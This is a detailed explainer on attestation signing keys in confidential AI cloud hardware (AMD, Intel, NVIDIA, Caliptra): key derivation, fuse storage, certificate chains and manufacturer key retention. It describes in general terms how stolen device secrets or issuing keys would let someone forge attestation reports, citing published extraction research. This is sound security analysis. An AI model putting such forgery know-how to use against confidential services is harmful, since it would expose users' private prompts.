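# Attestation signing keys in confidential AI cloud hardware: storage, access and continued manufacturing

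## What does an attestation key prove, and which keys must stay secret?

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a computer gives a distant party cryptographic evidence of what hardware it is and what software it has started. Confidential AI services depend on it because their users send private prompts, such as a question about a diagnosis, to machines that a company owns and runs. Encrypting a prompt in transit protects it only until it reaches the machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the announcement of Apple's own confidential AI service, explains that a large model needs unencrypted access to the request, which rules out the end-to-end encryption that protects messages between phones. A confidential service therefore runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The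 user's device cannot tell over a network whether a server has a TEE, so it needs proof before it sends anything. That proof is a digital signature made with the attestation key, a private key that belongs to one machine.

### The check, step by step

SEV-SNP, a technology from the chip maker AMD, turns a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others) into a TEE. The result is called a confidential virtual machine. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe how a remote party checks one, and they note that Intel's rival technology, TDX, differs mostly in naming and firmware details.

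The user's device first sends a new random number, which the virtual machine must return inside the signed report. This prevents an operator from recording a genuine report and replaying it later from another machine. The virtual machine also creates a key pair for the encrypted connection and puts a hash of the public key (a short fingerprint computed from it) in the report. AMD's report format has 64 bytes for such data. If a virtual machine needs to include more, it inserts a hash of all the data instead. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a report establishes the properties of an environment, but something further has to tie those properties to the endpoint that receives the user's data. Without that link, an operator could fetch a valid report from a real confidential virtual machine and present it on a connection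 that ends somewhere else.

The measurement of the software dates from the moment the virtual machine started. A small separate processor on the AMD chip, the AMD Secure Processor, takes in the initial memory one page at a time and keeps a running hash:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, its address, its type, its permissions)

Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final digest. In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, its Linux kernel, the small initial file system and the kernel's start-up options. It does not cover files that the virtual machine later reads from disk or downloads, unless the measured software checks them.

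When the virtual machine requests a report, the Secure Processor assembles about a kilobyte of data and signs it with the attestation key. The virtual machine supplies 64 of these bytes, but the Secure Processor fills in the measurement, the firmware versions and the chip's identifier, so a virtual machine cannot obtain a report that identifies it as a different program.

The user's device now has a signature from a key that is new to it. A certificate chain connects that key to one the device already has. Each certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and the key in one certificate verifies the signature on the next. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines three keys.

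- The AMD Root Key (ARK) is the root key for one product family, such as the processors code-named Milan or Genoa. It signs its own certificate and the certificate of the ASK.
- The AMD SEV Key (ASK) is the intermediate key for the same family. It signs the certificates of individual chips.
- The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) is the attestation key. It is unique to one chip running one particular combination of firmware versions, because the chip computes it from a built-in secret and those version numbers. It signs the report.

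The device can download the certificates, and a list of revoked ones, from AMD's Key Distribution System. It should compare the ARK with a copy already in its own software. Otherwise, an attacker on the network could supply a fake root and a fake chain below it, and every signature would verify.

A valid chain proves only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. The device still has to check that the random number and the connection key are the right ones, that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough and that the measurement matches software it has reason to accept. Asad and colleagues explain that this last check requires whoever deploys the software to compute the expected digest in advance, which works only if others can rebuild each component byte for byte. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a service in which the phone looks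 up the measurements in a ledger kept by a third party. If they match, the phone encrypts the request with a short-lived key that Meta cannot access, and sends it. A company can also protect its model by storing it in encrypted form and releasing the decryption key only to a virtual machine that has passed the check.

An attestation report shows that specific software started on a specific kind of chip, but only while nobody has a copy of the signing key outside the chip. The measurement in the report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is well written or free of malicious code. The report also can't rule out a break-in after it was made.

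### Checking the GPU as well

Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and sit outside the CPU's protected area. NVIDIA's recent GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to them. This mode requires an Intel CPU with TDX or an AMD CPU with SEV, preferably SEV-SNP (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The confidential virtual machine on the CPU controls the GPU and exchanges encrypted data with it, so the user needs evidence about both.

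The GPU produces its own signed report. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of five certificates that supports the report's signature. NVIDIA's root certifies a key for the GPU model, which certifies a provisioning key, which certifies an identity key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. The identity key certifies the key that signs reports. The verifier checks with NVIDIA's online status service whether any certificate has been withdrawn, then compares the GPU's measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Gu and colleagues had to assemble parts of this account from patents, a conference talk and the one open-source component, and their sources disagree about which processor inside the GPU produces the report.

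There are several ways to join the two checks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) examined an Intel and NVIDIA combination in which the user verifies both reports, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain validates. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a tighter method, in which the virtual machine puts the GPU's report in the user-data field of the CPU's report, so one CPU signature covers both.

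In either case, trust depends more on the CPU than on the GPU, so *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, treats the CPU as the trust anchor. In the process that Gu and colleagues traced, the software that checks the GPU runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so if the CPU report were forged, the user could not tell whether anyone had checked the GPU.

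### Services that rely on attestation in 2026

Apple's Private Cloud Compute first ran on Apple's own chips, and Apple certified each server's keys after inspecting the hardware. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that combines AMD-based TEEs with hardened servers for Google's own AI chips. Google gives a server a secret key only after attestation succeeds, and users' devices connect only to servers that can show they control that key. Meta's Private Processing uses AMD and NVIDIA hardware, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), and PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* identifies the CPU technology as SEV-SNP. Since May 2026,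 Private Processing has also run Incognito Chat, a mode of Meta's assistant. Its conversations disappear by default when a session ends, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. Kerner's *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere adopted confidential computing in September 2026 for Model Vault, a service for businesses.

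### Four kinds of secret

A thief with a copy of one server's attestation key can forge its reports on an ordinary computer with no TEE. When a user's device connects, the thief writes a report containing the measurement of the approved software, the random number the device just sent and the hash of the thief's own connection key. The thief signs the report with the stolen key and attaches the genuine chip's certificate. The report passes every check, so the device sends a prompt that the thief can read.

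The forgeries are limited because they all carry one chip's identifier and one set of firmware versions. In AMD's design, the key for one version does not let anyone compute the key for a later one, so the stolen VCEK stops working once users' devices require newer firmware. Until then, the thief can sign reports for any number of victims. The standard check does not establish where the chip is or how many computers are using its identity at once.

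An AMD chip computes its attestation key, the VCEK, from a device secret unique to that chip. A thief who has this secret can compute the chip's VCEK for every firmware version, past and future, so updating the firmware does not make the chip trustworthy again. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. The thief can also get the matching certificates, because AMD's specification lets customers fetch them ahead of time for firmware that AMD has not yet released.

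Both of those thefts concern a single chip. If a manufacturer keeps copies of its chips' device secrets, or the means to recompute them, one intrusion there would let a thief forge reports for all of those chips without touching the machines or leaving a trace on them. AMD openly holds related secrets. It offers an alternative attestation key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK), to cloud providers that would rather not reveal which physical chip a customer is using. VLEK certificates carry no chip identifier. Asad and colleagues write that AMD maintains the seeds for these keys, and AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes providers requesting key material and certificates from AMD's system. Someone who stole a provider's seed could presumably sign reports that pass for any of that provider's machines.

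A thief with an issuing key can forge attestation reports without a chip or any chip's secret. Whoever holds the ASK can generate a key pair and sign a certificate stating that it belongs to a Milan processor with a made-up identifier. Reports signed with that key pair then verify like any others, and the thief can invent as many processors as desired. A device that always fetches the chip's certificate directly from AMD would notice a problem, because AMD's server returns an error for an identifier that does not exist, but a device that accepts a certificate delivered with the report or from a cache would not. The ARK is more dangerous still, because its holder could certify a new intermediate key and, since AMD also permits the ARK to sign revocation lists, produce a false list of which certificates are still good.

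Anyone who holds a manufacturer's firmware signing keys can undermine all of these protections, because a chip that accepts malicious firmware as genuine may reveal its secrets or sign false reports.

### Using a key and reading it

The check cannot work without secret signing keys, although having none would be safest. Each report has to include a random number that the user's device picks just before the report is made, so AMD cannot sign reports at the factory and store them on the chip. Something in the machine must be able to sign each report as it is made. Replacing the signature with a password shared between chip and user would be less secure, because every user could then forge reports for everyone else.

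New chips need certificates, and an existing AMD chip needs a new one after each security update that raises its firmware version. According to AMD's specification, its system generates each VCEK certificate on request and does not store it. The ASK, which signs these certificates, must therefore be available whenever a customer requests one. Asad and colleagues report that AMD uses the ARK only to sign the ASK for each product family.

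People can be allowed to sign with a key without being able to copy it. AMD's Key Distribution System runs on hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that use a private key on command and are designed not to reveal it. An employee with access to an HSM can submit a certificate and get back a signature without ever seeing the key. The HSM can keep a record of what it signed, and if the company withdraws the employee's access, the employee can no longer sign. Someone who has read the key itself can keep signing anywhere, without any log showing it, for as long as anyone accepts the key.

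Similarly, every confidential virtual machine on an AMD server can request a report signed with the VCEK, but none can read the key. The processor also restricts what the VCEK signs, because it takes the measurement itself. An HSM that holds an issuing key generally cannot check whether a public key submitted for certification came from a real chip. Someone with permission to use the ASK for one afternoon, but not to copy it, could therefore still obtain a certificate for a machine that does not exist. AMD's chip certificates are valid for seven years.

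## Where in the chip is the secret kept, and how is the attestation key derived from it?

A server must be able to sign attestation reports after every restart, for years, so its chip needs a secret that survives without power. The chip usually stores a device secret and computes the attestation key from it during start-up, rather than storing the attestation key itself.

Most chips keep the device secret in fuses, tiny links that a pulse of high voltage alters permanently. Each fuse holds one bit. In Caliptra, the open design by CHIPS Alliance (2025) for the security block inside data-centre chips, an untouched fuse is a 0 and a burned fuse is a 1. A factory writes a random 512-bit secret by burning roughly half of 512 fuses. Nobody can turn a 1 back into a 0, but an owner scrapping a chip can destroy the secret by burning the remaining fuses.

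Fuses can also degrade, and a single wrong bit would give the chip a different attestation key that no longer matched the chip's certificate. AMD's Milan processors have space for 20 bytes of error-correcting data for a 32-byte secret, but Shen and Qin found that AMD had left the correction switched off.

### Getting the secret into the chip

A manufacturer can generate the secret outside the chip and inject it during production, as Intel does with one of its two secrets. According to Safeheron, a company that sells security software for digital assets, a dedicated HSM at a site called the Intel Key Generation Facility produces the random number. An HSM is a good source of random numbers, but with injection the secret exists outside the chip, at least briefly. Any computer, cable or test machine between the HSM and the fuses could copy it. CHIPS Alliance, which allows injection as an option,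 tells vendors to consider whether this equipment could also write the same secret into several devices. Those chips would have the same keys, so an attacker who extracted the secret from one could compromise them all. Injection also makes it easy for the manufacturer to keep a copy.

A chip can instead generate its own secret and write it to its fuses. In Caliptra, factory equipment sets a request bit through the chip's test port and restarts the chip. The boot code checks that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, reads 512 bits from the on-chip random number generator and sends them to the circuit that programs the fuses. It then sets a flag for success or failure, which the equipment can read, though it cannot read the 512 bits.

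This removes the need to trust the factory's network with the secret, but a faulty generator could produce numbers that an attacker can guess. The specification of the boot code, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, includes health tests for the generator. By default, one of them fails if an output repeats the same bit 41 times in a row. The factory's equipment still carries the chip's new public key to the issuer, so an attacker at the factory could substitute a different public key without learning the chip's secret.

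Instead of storing the secret, a third method uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on tiny, uncontrollable differences between chips. Some PUFs use memory cells, which tend to settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The chip recomputes its secret from this pattern at every start, so the fuses contain no secret to inspect while it is off. However, a few cells do not always settle at the same value, so the chip needs correction data recorded during production, and designers must ensure that this data does not reveal the secret.

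Caliptra's boot code can use a secret from a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead of one from fuses. CHIPS Alliance allows PUF data to be loaded from memory outside the chip before the keys exist, and requires the boot code to include a hash of that data in the measurements. The 2025 specification says the security effects of this step were still being analyzed.

Intel may use a PUF to protect the data in a chip's fuses rather than to replace the fuses. *Intel SGX*, a set of anonymous technical notes in Chinese from chip-security-notes, says the chip encrypts its PUF output with a key built into the circuitry and sends it to Intel's key generation server. The server decrypts the output and uses it to encrypt the data for that chip's fuses. If the notes are right, the PUF output leaves the chip during production, so anyone who had the built-in key and could listen to the exchange would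 learn the output. The notes are weak evidence of what Intel ships.

Chip makers encrypt fuse contents because a well-equipped laboratory can read fuses by taking a chip apart. Safeheron says this is why Intel's fuses hold only encrypted keys. Caliptra also encrypts its fuse contents, using a key built into the circuit design and therefore shared by every chip of that design. CHIPS Alliance expects such a key to lose all its value within a number of quarters, because an attacker can find it by dismantling one chip, and nobody will notice one missing part. After that, the main obstacle is that reading a particular chip's fuses should destroy the chip.

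CHIPS Alliance reasons that a thief who has extracted the secret of a destroyed chip would usually have to slip a counterfeit into the supply chain to use it. This is less of an obstacle in confidential AI, because a distant user cannot tell that the chip no longer exists. A dishonest operator could buy a genuine chip, destroy it to read its secret and then forge reports in its name. Extraction that leaves the chip working is worse, because the chip can then go to a customer who has no reason to suspect it. Someone who handles chips before delivery has almost unlimited time to try.

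### Intel: two secrets and two small programs

Intel's attestation keys come from SGX, an older technology that protects part of a program in an isolated area called an enclave. TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, uses the same keys with small changes to the data exchanged, according to *Keys and Key Management*, documentation from the confidential computing company enclaive.

Each processor has two secrets in its fuses, the root provisioning key and the root sealing key. *Intel encryption technology SGX*, from the German technology outlet heise, reports that Intel no longer publishes documentation on the root provisioning key. Descriptions of that key therefore rely on older or secondary sources, which agree that Intel keeps a copy of it but not of the root sealing key.

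Sources disagree about where the root sealing key comes from. According to Morphisms' *key derivation*, a set of technical notes, the key is generated inside the processor. Intel states on a support page last reviewed in July 2024 that it removes all traces of the key from its systems after burning it into the fuses. This implies that the key existed outside the chip, so its secrecy would depend partly on a deletion that outsiders cannot check.

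No program can read either secret. An enclave can only use a root secret through an instruction called EGETKEY, which computes a new key from that secret and other inputs. These include the type of key, the enclave's attributes, security version numbers and an identity, which is either a hash of the enclave's code or a hash identifying whoever signed it. The processor supplies the identity from its own records, so an enclave cannot claim a false one. An enclave can request a key for its current security version or an older one, but not a newer one.

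Two enclaves use this instruction to produce a signed report:

1. The provisioning certification enclave, which Intel signs, derives the provisioning certification key (PCK). Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that an enclave with a different signer would get a different key from the same instruction.
2. The quoting enclave derives a seal key, which is a key for protecting its own data, and derives the attestation key from that. In a question on Intel's community forum, Danko cites an Intel paper for this step, and the reply confirms that seal keys descend from the root sealing key.
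3. The provisioning certification enclave signs a statement that the attestation key is genuine. Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines this as the purpose of the PCK.
4. The quoting enclave signs the report with the attestation key.

The user's device checks these links in reverse, starting from Intel's certificate for the PCK. Intel offers a separate PCK certificate for each security level of a platform, so an update to the processor's security components can result in a new PCK, much as an AMD update results in a new VCEK.

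heise describes the PCK as a product of both root secrets, but Sharemind derives it from the root provisioning key alone. Sharemind's account fits better with the other evidence. The Fedora Project, which packages Intel's enclaves for Linux, describes the certification enclave's key as known only to the enclave and Intel. Intel could not compute that key from its stored copy if the calculation also required a root sealing key that it had deleted.

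Intel does not have a processor's root sealing key, so it cannot compute the processor's attestation key. However, anyone who has the root provisioning key can forge reports that would verify, without needing the root sealing key. They can compute the PCK, create a new attestation key and use the PCK to sign a statement that the new key is genuine.

### AMD: one seed and a chain of hashes

AMD's first two generations of confidential processors, Naples and Rome, had one permanent signing key, the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK). The firmware version was only a field in the attestation report. An attacker who took over old, faulty firmware could copy the key and forge a report with any version number, and no update could fix this. With SEV-SNP, AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version.

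A smaller version of the scheme is easier to follow. Suppose a chip supports only four firmware versions, numbered 0 to 3, and its fuses hold a root seed s. Let H be a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The boot code gives each version a different value:

| Firmware version | Value it receives | Number of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | s | 0 |
| 2 | H(s) | 1 |
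| 1 | H(H(s)) | 2 |
| 0 | H(H(H(s))) | 3 |

When version 1 starts, the boot code hashes s twice and passes the result, v, to the firmware. The firmware can hash v once more to get version 0's value, H(H(H(s))). Version 2's value is H(s), which the firmware cannot get from v because it cannot run H backwards, and with 256-bit values there are far too many candidates to try. An attacker who takes over version 1 can therefore sign as version 1 or version 0, but not as version 2 or version 3.

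Someone who has s can apply H zero, one, two or three times and obtain all four values.

AMD has published nothing about how it protects this seed, so Shen and Qin worked out the real scheme on Milan by reverse engineering. It has four layers:

- Layer 0 is the boot ROM, code that AMD builds permanently into the chip.
- Layer 1 is the bootloader, which the chip loads from a separate memory chip on the circuit board.
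- Layer 2 is the SEV firmware, which produces attestation reports.
- Layer 3 is the microcode, the updatable low-level instructions of the main processor cores.

The boot ROM never changes, so it needs no version number. Each of the other layers has an 8-bit security version from 0 to 255 and its own hash chain. A layer at version n gets the chain's starting value hashed 255 − n times, so a bootloader at version 4 gets the root seed hashed 251 times. Hashing that result once more, with a block of zeros in front, gives the starting value for the next layer's chain. Without the zeros, the extra hash would produce the bootloader's version 3 value, and the two chains would overlap.

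The second chain uses the SEV firmware's version and the third uses the microcode's. The processor computes the VCEK from the final value, so raising any of the three version numbers produces a different key.

Each layer also passes on the value for the version just below the current one, so that an updated machine can produce reports with an older version's key. AMD supports this for customers who need to roll back. Version 255, the highest, gets the starting value with no hashes applied. Shen and Qin regard getting version 255's key material as equivalent to having the root seed. The protection therefore depends on AMD never signing faulty bootloader firmware with that number.

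Milan has a second 32-byte seed in its fuses for the old CEK, which AMD kept for compatibility with earlier virtual machines. The CEK's public half now serves as the chip's identifier, which a user's device sends to AMD to request the right certificate. Cloud providers load the VLEK, their alternative key, onto the chip through a channel that the VCEK protects; the fuses do not hold it. Shen and Qin's reconstruction locates the root seed but does not establish whether AMD generates it on the chip or injects it.

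### NVIDIA: a key that depends on the firmware's contents

In NVIDIA's GPUs, the attestation key depends on a measurement of the firmware instead of a version number. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the process on the H100 from experiments, patents and the open parts of NVIDIA's software.

The Device Identity Key, stored in the GPU's fuses, certifies the attestation key but does not sign reports. During start-up, a small processor on the GPU receives firmware from the driver in the confidential virtual machine and checks NVIDIA's signature on it. The GPU then computes the attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware.

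The GPU calculates its attestation key at start-up, so changing the firmware leads to a different key the next time it starts. Gu and colleagues mention no random input, so a GPU with unchanged firmware would presumably compute the same key each time. The reconstruction does not establish whether the "fused secret" is the Device Identity Key itself or a separate value.

This resembles the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a general method defined by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. In DICE, each stage of start-up measures the next stage before running it, mixes the measurement with its own secret and passes on only the result. A change anywhere in the sequence therefore changes every key after it.

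If AMD releases two different bootloaders with the same version number, the VCEK is the same for both, so the key cannot be used to tell the good one from the bad one. DICE avoids this problem by deriving keys from a measurement of the firmware. However, a DICE device with new firmware cannot compute the keys that belonged to its old firmware, so it loses the deliberate rollback that AMD supports. Shen and Qin suggest a DICE-like scheme as a possible repair for AMD and acknowledge this drawback.

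The methods also differ in who certifies a new key. An updated AMD chip needs another certificate from AMD, but the GPU's identity key certifies the new attestation key locally. This requires the GPU to keep a permanent key that can certify other keys. A thief who copied it could certify an attestation key for any firmware, including firmware that the GPU has never run.

### Caliptra: a manufacturer's identity and an owner's identity

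Caliptra follows DICE more formally, and its designers publish the specification and the code. AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to version 2.0. CHIPS Alliance says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and can produce its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds.

It starts with the unique device secret (UDS), the 512-bit number in the fuses that comes from injection or on-chip generation. Three calculations follow, where K is a keyed hash, a function that mixes a secret with other data and cannot feasibly be reversed. Slightly simplified, they are:

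manufacturer's secret = K(UDS, a fixed label)

owner's secret = K(manufacturer's secret, field entropy)

firmware's secret = K(owner's secret, measurements of the firmware and security settings)

The chip computes key pairs from each of these secrets. The manufacturer's secret produces the Initial Device Identity (IDevID), which stays the same for the life of the chip. The chip's vendor certifies the IDevID during production, and the certificate expires at the end of the year 9999. The owner's secret produces the Local Device Identity (LDevID). The firmware's secret produces an alias key, so called because it represents the device only while the device runs that firmware.

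Each identity signs the certificate for the next one. The first piece of firmware then repeats the process for the main firmware, which derives the keys that sign attestation evidence. At each of the first three stages, the chip makes one conventional elliptic-curve key pair and another that uses ML-DSA, an algorithm that should resist quantum computers.

Field entropy is a second random secret of 256 bits, which the chip's owner can add after delivery. The owner sends the chip a number, the chip should mix it with output from its own random number generator, and the result goes into an empty group of fuses. After the next reset, the chip has a new LDevID. CHIPS Alliance describes the space inconsistently, as four slots of 8 bytes and as two of 16. Either way, an owner can change the identity only a few times, so the buyer of a second-hand chip may have no slots left.

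Field entropy is meant to limit the damage if someone stole the UDS before delivery. The thief can compute the IDevID and, from it, a complete set of false keys. But once the owner adds field entropy, the thief cannot compute the chip's actual LDevID. The owner records that LDevID when installing the machine and then rejects any other, even one with a valid signature from the IDevID.

This works only if the owner records the right LDevID. The IDevID's signature is not enough to confirm that, because the thief could have made it. CHIPS Alliance therefore expects the owner to program the chip where a remote attacker cannot interfere. The method also fails if someone reads the fuses later, such as while the chip is away for repair. Caliptra has no general service for revoking an LDevID, so owners have to keep their own list of valid ones or revoke a certificate higher in the chain.

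Field entropy helps the user of a confidential AI service less than it helps the owner, which is usually the cloud company that the user does not want to have to trust. If the user's device accepts any LDevID signed by a genuine IDevID, a stolen UDS is still enough to fool the device. If the device also requires the LDevID to be on the cloud company's list, an outside thief has a second obstacle, but a cloud company that had obtained a stolen UDS could add a false entry.

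### Which code can read the secret?

None of the four designs gives ordinary software access to the fuses. They differ in what is allowed to use the secret and what later code receives.

| Design | Secret in the chip | What uses it directly | What later code receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Root provisioning key and root sealing key | The EGETKEY instruction | Keys specific to an enclave or its signer |
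| AMD Milan | Root seed | Boot ROM | Values for the current version and the one below it |
| NVIDIA H100 | Device Identity Key | A security processor called SEC2 | Signed certificates and reports |
| Caliptra | UDS and field entropy | Decryption and hashing circuits, under boot ROM control | The firmware's secret and alias key |

Gu and colleagues infer, partly from patents, that only SEC2 can access the NVIDIA key. They also associate the identity certificate with the boot ROM of a different processor on the GPU. In Intel's design, no software can access the root secrets, but the two enclaves handle the PCK and the attestation key as ordinary data in protected memory. Keeping those keys secret therefore depends on the enclaves' isolation as well as on the fuses.

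A chip's permanent root secret is safer if only the boot ROM can read it than if later firmware can too. Boot ROM is small, it runs before anything else, and an attacker cannot replace it. Later firmware is larger, takes commands from a host computer that may be hostile, and needs regular patches. If that firmware could read the secret, one bug in one old release would expose the chip's keys for all releases. The boot ROM should therefore finish using the secret and lock access to it before starting any code that someone can change. But nobody can patch the boot ROM, so a mistake in it lasts as long as the chip.

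On Milan, the boot ROM copies the seed from the fuses into its working memory and then closes a hardware latch, so reads of those fuses return zeros until the next power cycle. The boot ROM also erases the intermediate values for versions above the current one. Otherwise, a version 4 bootloader could read the version 5 value from memory, which would defeat the purpose of the hash chain.

Caliptra discards its secrets one at a time. The boot code in CHIPS Alliance's specification works through the following order:

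1. A circuit decrypts the UDS and field entropy into a key vault, a set of storage slots that the cryptographic circuits can use. The boot code then clears the original copies and the decryption key.
2. It computes the manufacturer's secret and erases the UDS.
3. It computes the owner's secret and erases the field entropy. The IDevID signs the LDevID's certificate, and the boot code erases the IDevID's private keys.
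4. It loads and checks the firmware, and computes the firmware's secret and alias key. The LDevID signs the alias key's certificate, and the boot code erases the LDevID's private keys.
5. It starts the firmware.

An attacker who then takes over the firmware can misuse the alias key, but its certificate contains the measurement of the faulty firmware, so users' devices can reject it once they receive notice of the fault. If the LDevID's private key were still available, the attacker could sign a certificate that pairs a new alias key with the measurement of the repaired firmware.

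Caliptra does leave some secrets in the vault for later use. One is a chain much like AMD's, which gives firmware the keys for its own security version and older ones, but not newer ones. The chain is meant to provide a secret that stays the same through routine updates but changes after a serious security fix, unlike a key that depends on exact measurements.

A chip's debugging port can also expose its secrets, because it lets engineers inspect the chip's internal state. Caliptra clears its secrets before it opens this port. It also includes the debugging state in the calculation of the alias key, so a chip that starts with debugging enabled cannot produce the key it would have in normal use.

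A lock has to prevent writing as well as reading. Milan's latch stops later firmware from reading the seed, but the bootloader can still use a separate circuit to program fuses. Shen and Qin used that access to recover the seed.

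## Does the manufacturer keep a copy of each chip's secret?

A chip's built-in protections don't cover a copy of its secret stored elsewhere. For each chip it makes, a manufacturer can keep either the device secret itself or a value that yields the same keys. Alternatively, it can record only the chip's public key and never hold the private key.

This choice matters most when firmware has a flaw. Suppose attackers take over version 1 of a chip's firmware and copy its attestation key. The manufacturer releases version 2, under which the chip computes a new key that needs a certificate. Asking the machine for its new public key is risky, because the attackers could send one of their own, signed with the stolen version 1 key. A manufacturer that has the device secret can compute the version 2 key itself and certify it without contacting the machine. Cloud companies can then download certificates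 for a whole fleet before they install the update.

If the manufacturer keeps no copy, recovering from the flaw requires a key on the chip that the flawed firmware could never access, such as the permanent identity keys in Caliptra and NVIDIA's GPUs. If later firmware can't read the identity key, the chip recovers as well as it would if the manufacturer had a copy, and there is no central store of secrets to steal.

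### Intel keeps one secret and says it erases the other

Intel keeps a copy of each processor's root provisioning key, from which it computes the PCK, but says it erases its copy of the root sealing key.

The best source on the provisioning key is *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four Intel engineers. It states that Intel "stores a copy of the Provisioning Root Key" and uses it to derive each processor's PCK and issue a certificate. Intel first published the text in March 2021, so it is good evidence of what Intel did then but weaker evidence of its current practice.

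Intel makes the erasure claim on a support page for customers who cannot validate that the sealing key is private from Intel. The page doesn't describe the deletion, name an auditor or suggest a test. Like Morphisms, *SinClave* (2023), a paper on SGX attestation, says that the processor generates its own sealing key. Intel would then have nothing to delete, but Intel is better placed than either source to know how the key is made.

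Much less is public about the Intel Key Generation Facility, where Intel reportedly generates the provisioning keys. An older Intel developer page lists it as the only available issuer of keys for EPID, a signature scheme Intel once used for attestation. Intel's *Attestation Services* now lists a different scheme as the only one SGX supports, so the older page is not reliable evidence of what the facility does today.

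The security company Positive Technologies studied the fuses that serve a separate security controller in Intel's chips. According to its *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key*, the facility generates the secrets for these fuses and encrypts them before sending them to the factory, so someone who intercepted them on the way would still need the decryption key, which is the same for all chips of one generation.

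| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Intel erases the root sealing key | Intel | Support page, last reviewed in July 2024 |
| Intel stores a copy of the root provisioning key | Johnson and colleagues | Intel paper from 2021, reposted in 2025 |
| An HSM in a protected data centre holds the copies | heise | Press summary of older SGX documents |
| An HSM at an offline site generates the keys, and databases hold them all | Morphisms | Third-party notes |
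| The facility is a secure server connected to the factory's programming equipment | Positive Technologies | The researchers' guess |

heise and Morphisms may be describing the same arrangement. A company can store millions of encrypted secrets in an ordinary database and keep the key that decrypts them in an HSM. None of these sources explains who at Intel can use the stored keys or how many people must approve it.

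### Intel servers with several processors

A server with more than one Intel processor uses extra keys, because software has to get the same answer whichever processor it runs on. Intel's guide to these servers describes how the machine gets them:

1. When someone assembles the server, its processors generate random platform keys and share them. Each processor encrypts its own copy with its permanent hardware key.
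2. The processors produce a manifest, a file that contains the platform keys in a form that only Intel's registration service can decrypt. Each processor signs it.
3. The service checks that the signatures come from genuine processors in good standing. It then uses the platform keys to work out the server's PCK, and certifies it.

The server's owner can choose whether Intel keeps the platform keys. With direct registration, Intel stores them in encrypted form. With indirect registration, Intel's service uses them only long enough to create the certificate and then keeps just a description of the platform, so the owner has to save the manifest and submit it again whenever the server needs another certificate.

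A "Cached Keys" flag in the PCK certificate records the choice, and nobody can change it from true to false for the same set of platform keys. A user's device could therefore refuse servers whose keys Intel has stored. However, the flag is Intel's statement about its own database, so a user who doubts the erasure claim has the same reason to doubt the flag.

Intel probably keeps some secrets under indirect registration too. Each processor signs the manifest with a registration key derived from its permanent hardware key. The registration key changes whenever a microcode patch raises the microcode's security version, and Intel then issues a new certificate for every processor. The simplest explanation is that Intel computes the new registration keys from secrets it has kept, although it could have recorded the public keys for future versions in advance. If Intel does keep such secrets, anyone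 who stole one could presumably invent a set of platform keys, sign a manifest for them and have Intel certify the result.

### AMD can certify keys that no chip has used

AMD writes that the HSMs and other equipment of its Key Distribution System manage "various cryptographic resources" but does not say whether these include each chip's seed. The way the system issues certificates suggests that they do.

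To get a certificate for a VCEK, a customer sends AMD the processor family, the chip's identifier and a set of firmware version numbers. The request contains no public key and no message from the chip. The returned certificate still contains the right public key, so AMD's system must be able to look that key up or compute it.

Looking it up would take an enormous table. AMD accepts four version numbers for its Milan and Genoa processors. Three can range from 0 to 127 and the fourth from 0 to 255, which gives

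128 × 128 × 128 × 256 = 536,870,912

possible keys for each chip. At 96 bytes per public key, the table for a single chip would fill about 52 gigabytes. The newer Turin processors have a fifth version number, which raises the count to about 69 billion. AMD could manage with a much smaller table if it served only the versions it expected to release. But the specification invites customers to request any version in the legal range. (The same document lists a version above the latest one as an error, so the real service may be stricter.)

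Computing the public key requires a secret. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), a study of attacks on AMD's security processor, reconstructed the calculation. The chip mixes a secret from its fuses with the firmware version numbers, expands the result into 56 random-looking bytes, and turns those into the private key. Someone who knows only the chip's identifier and firmware versions cannot reproduce the calculation.

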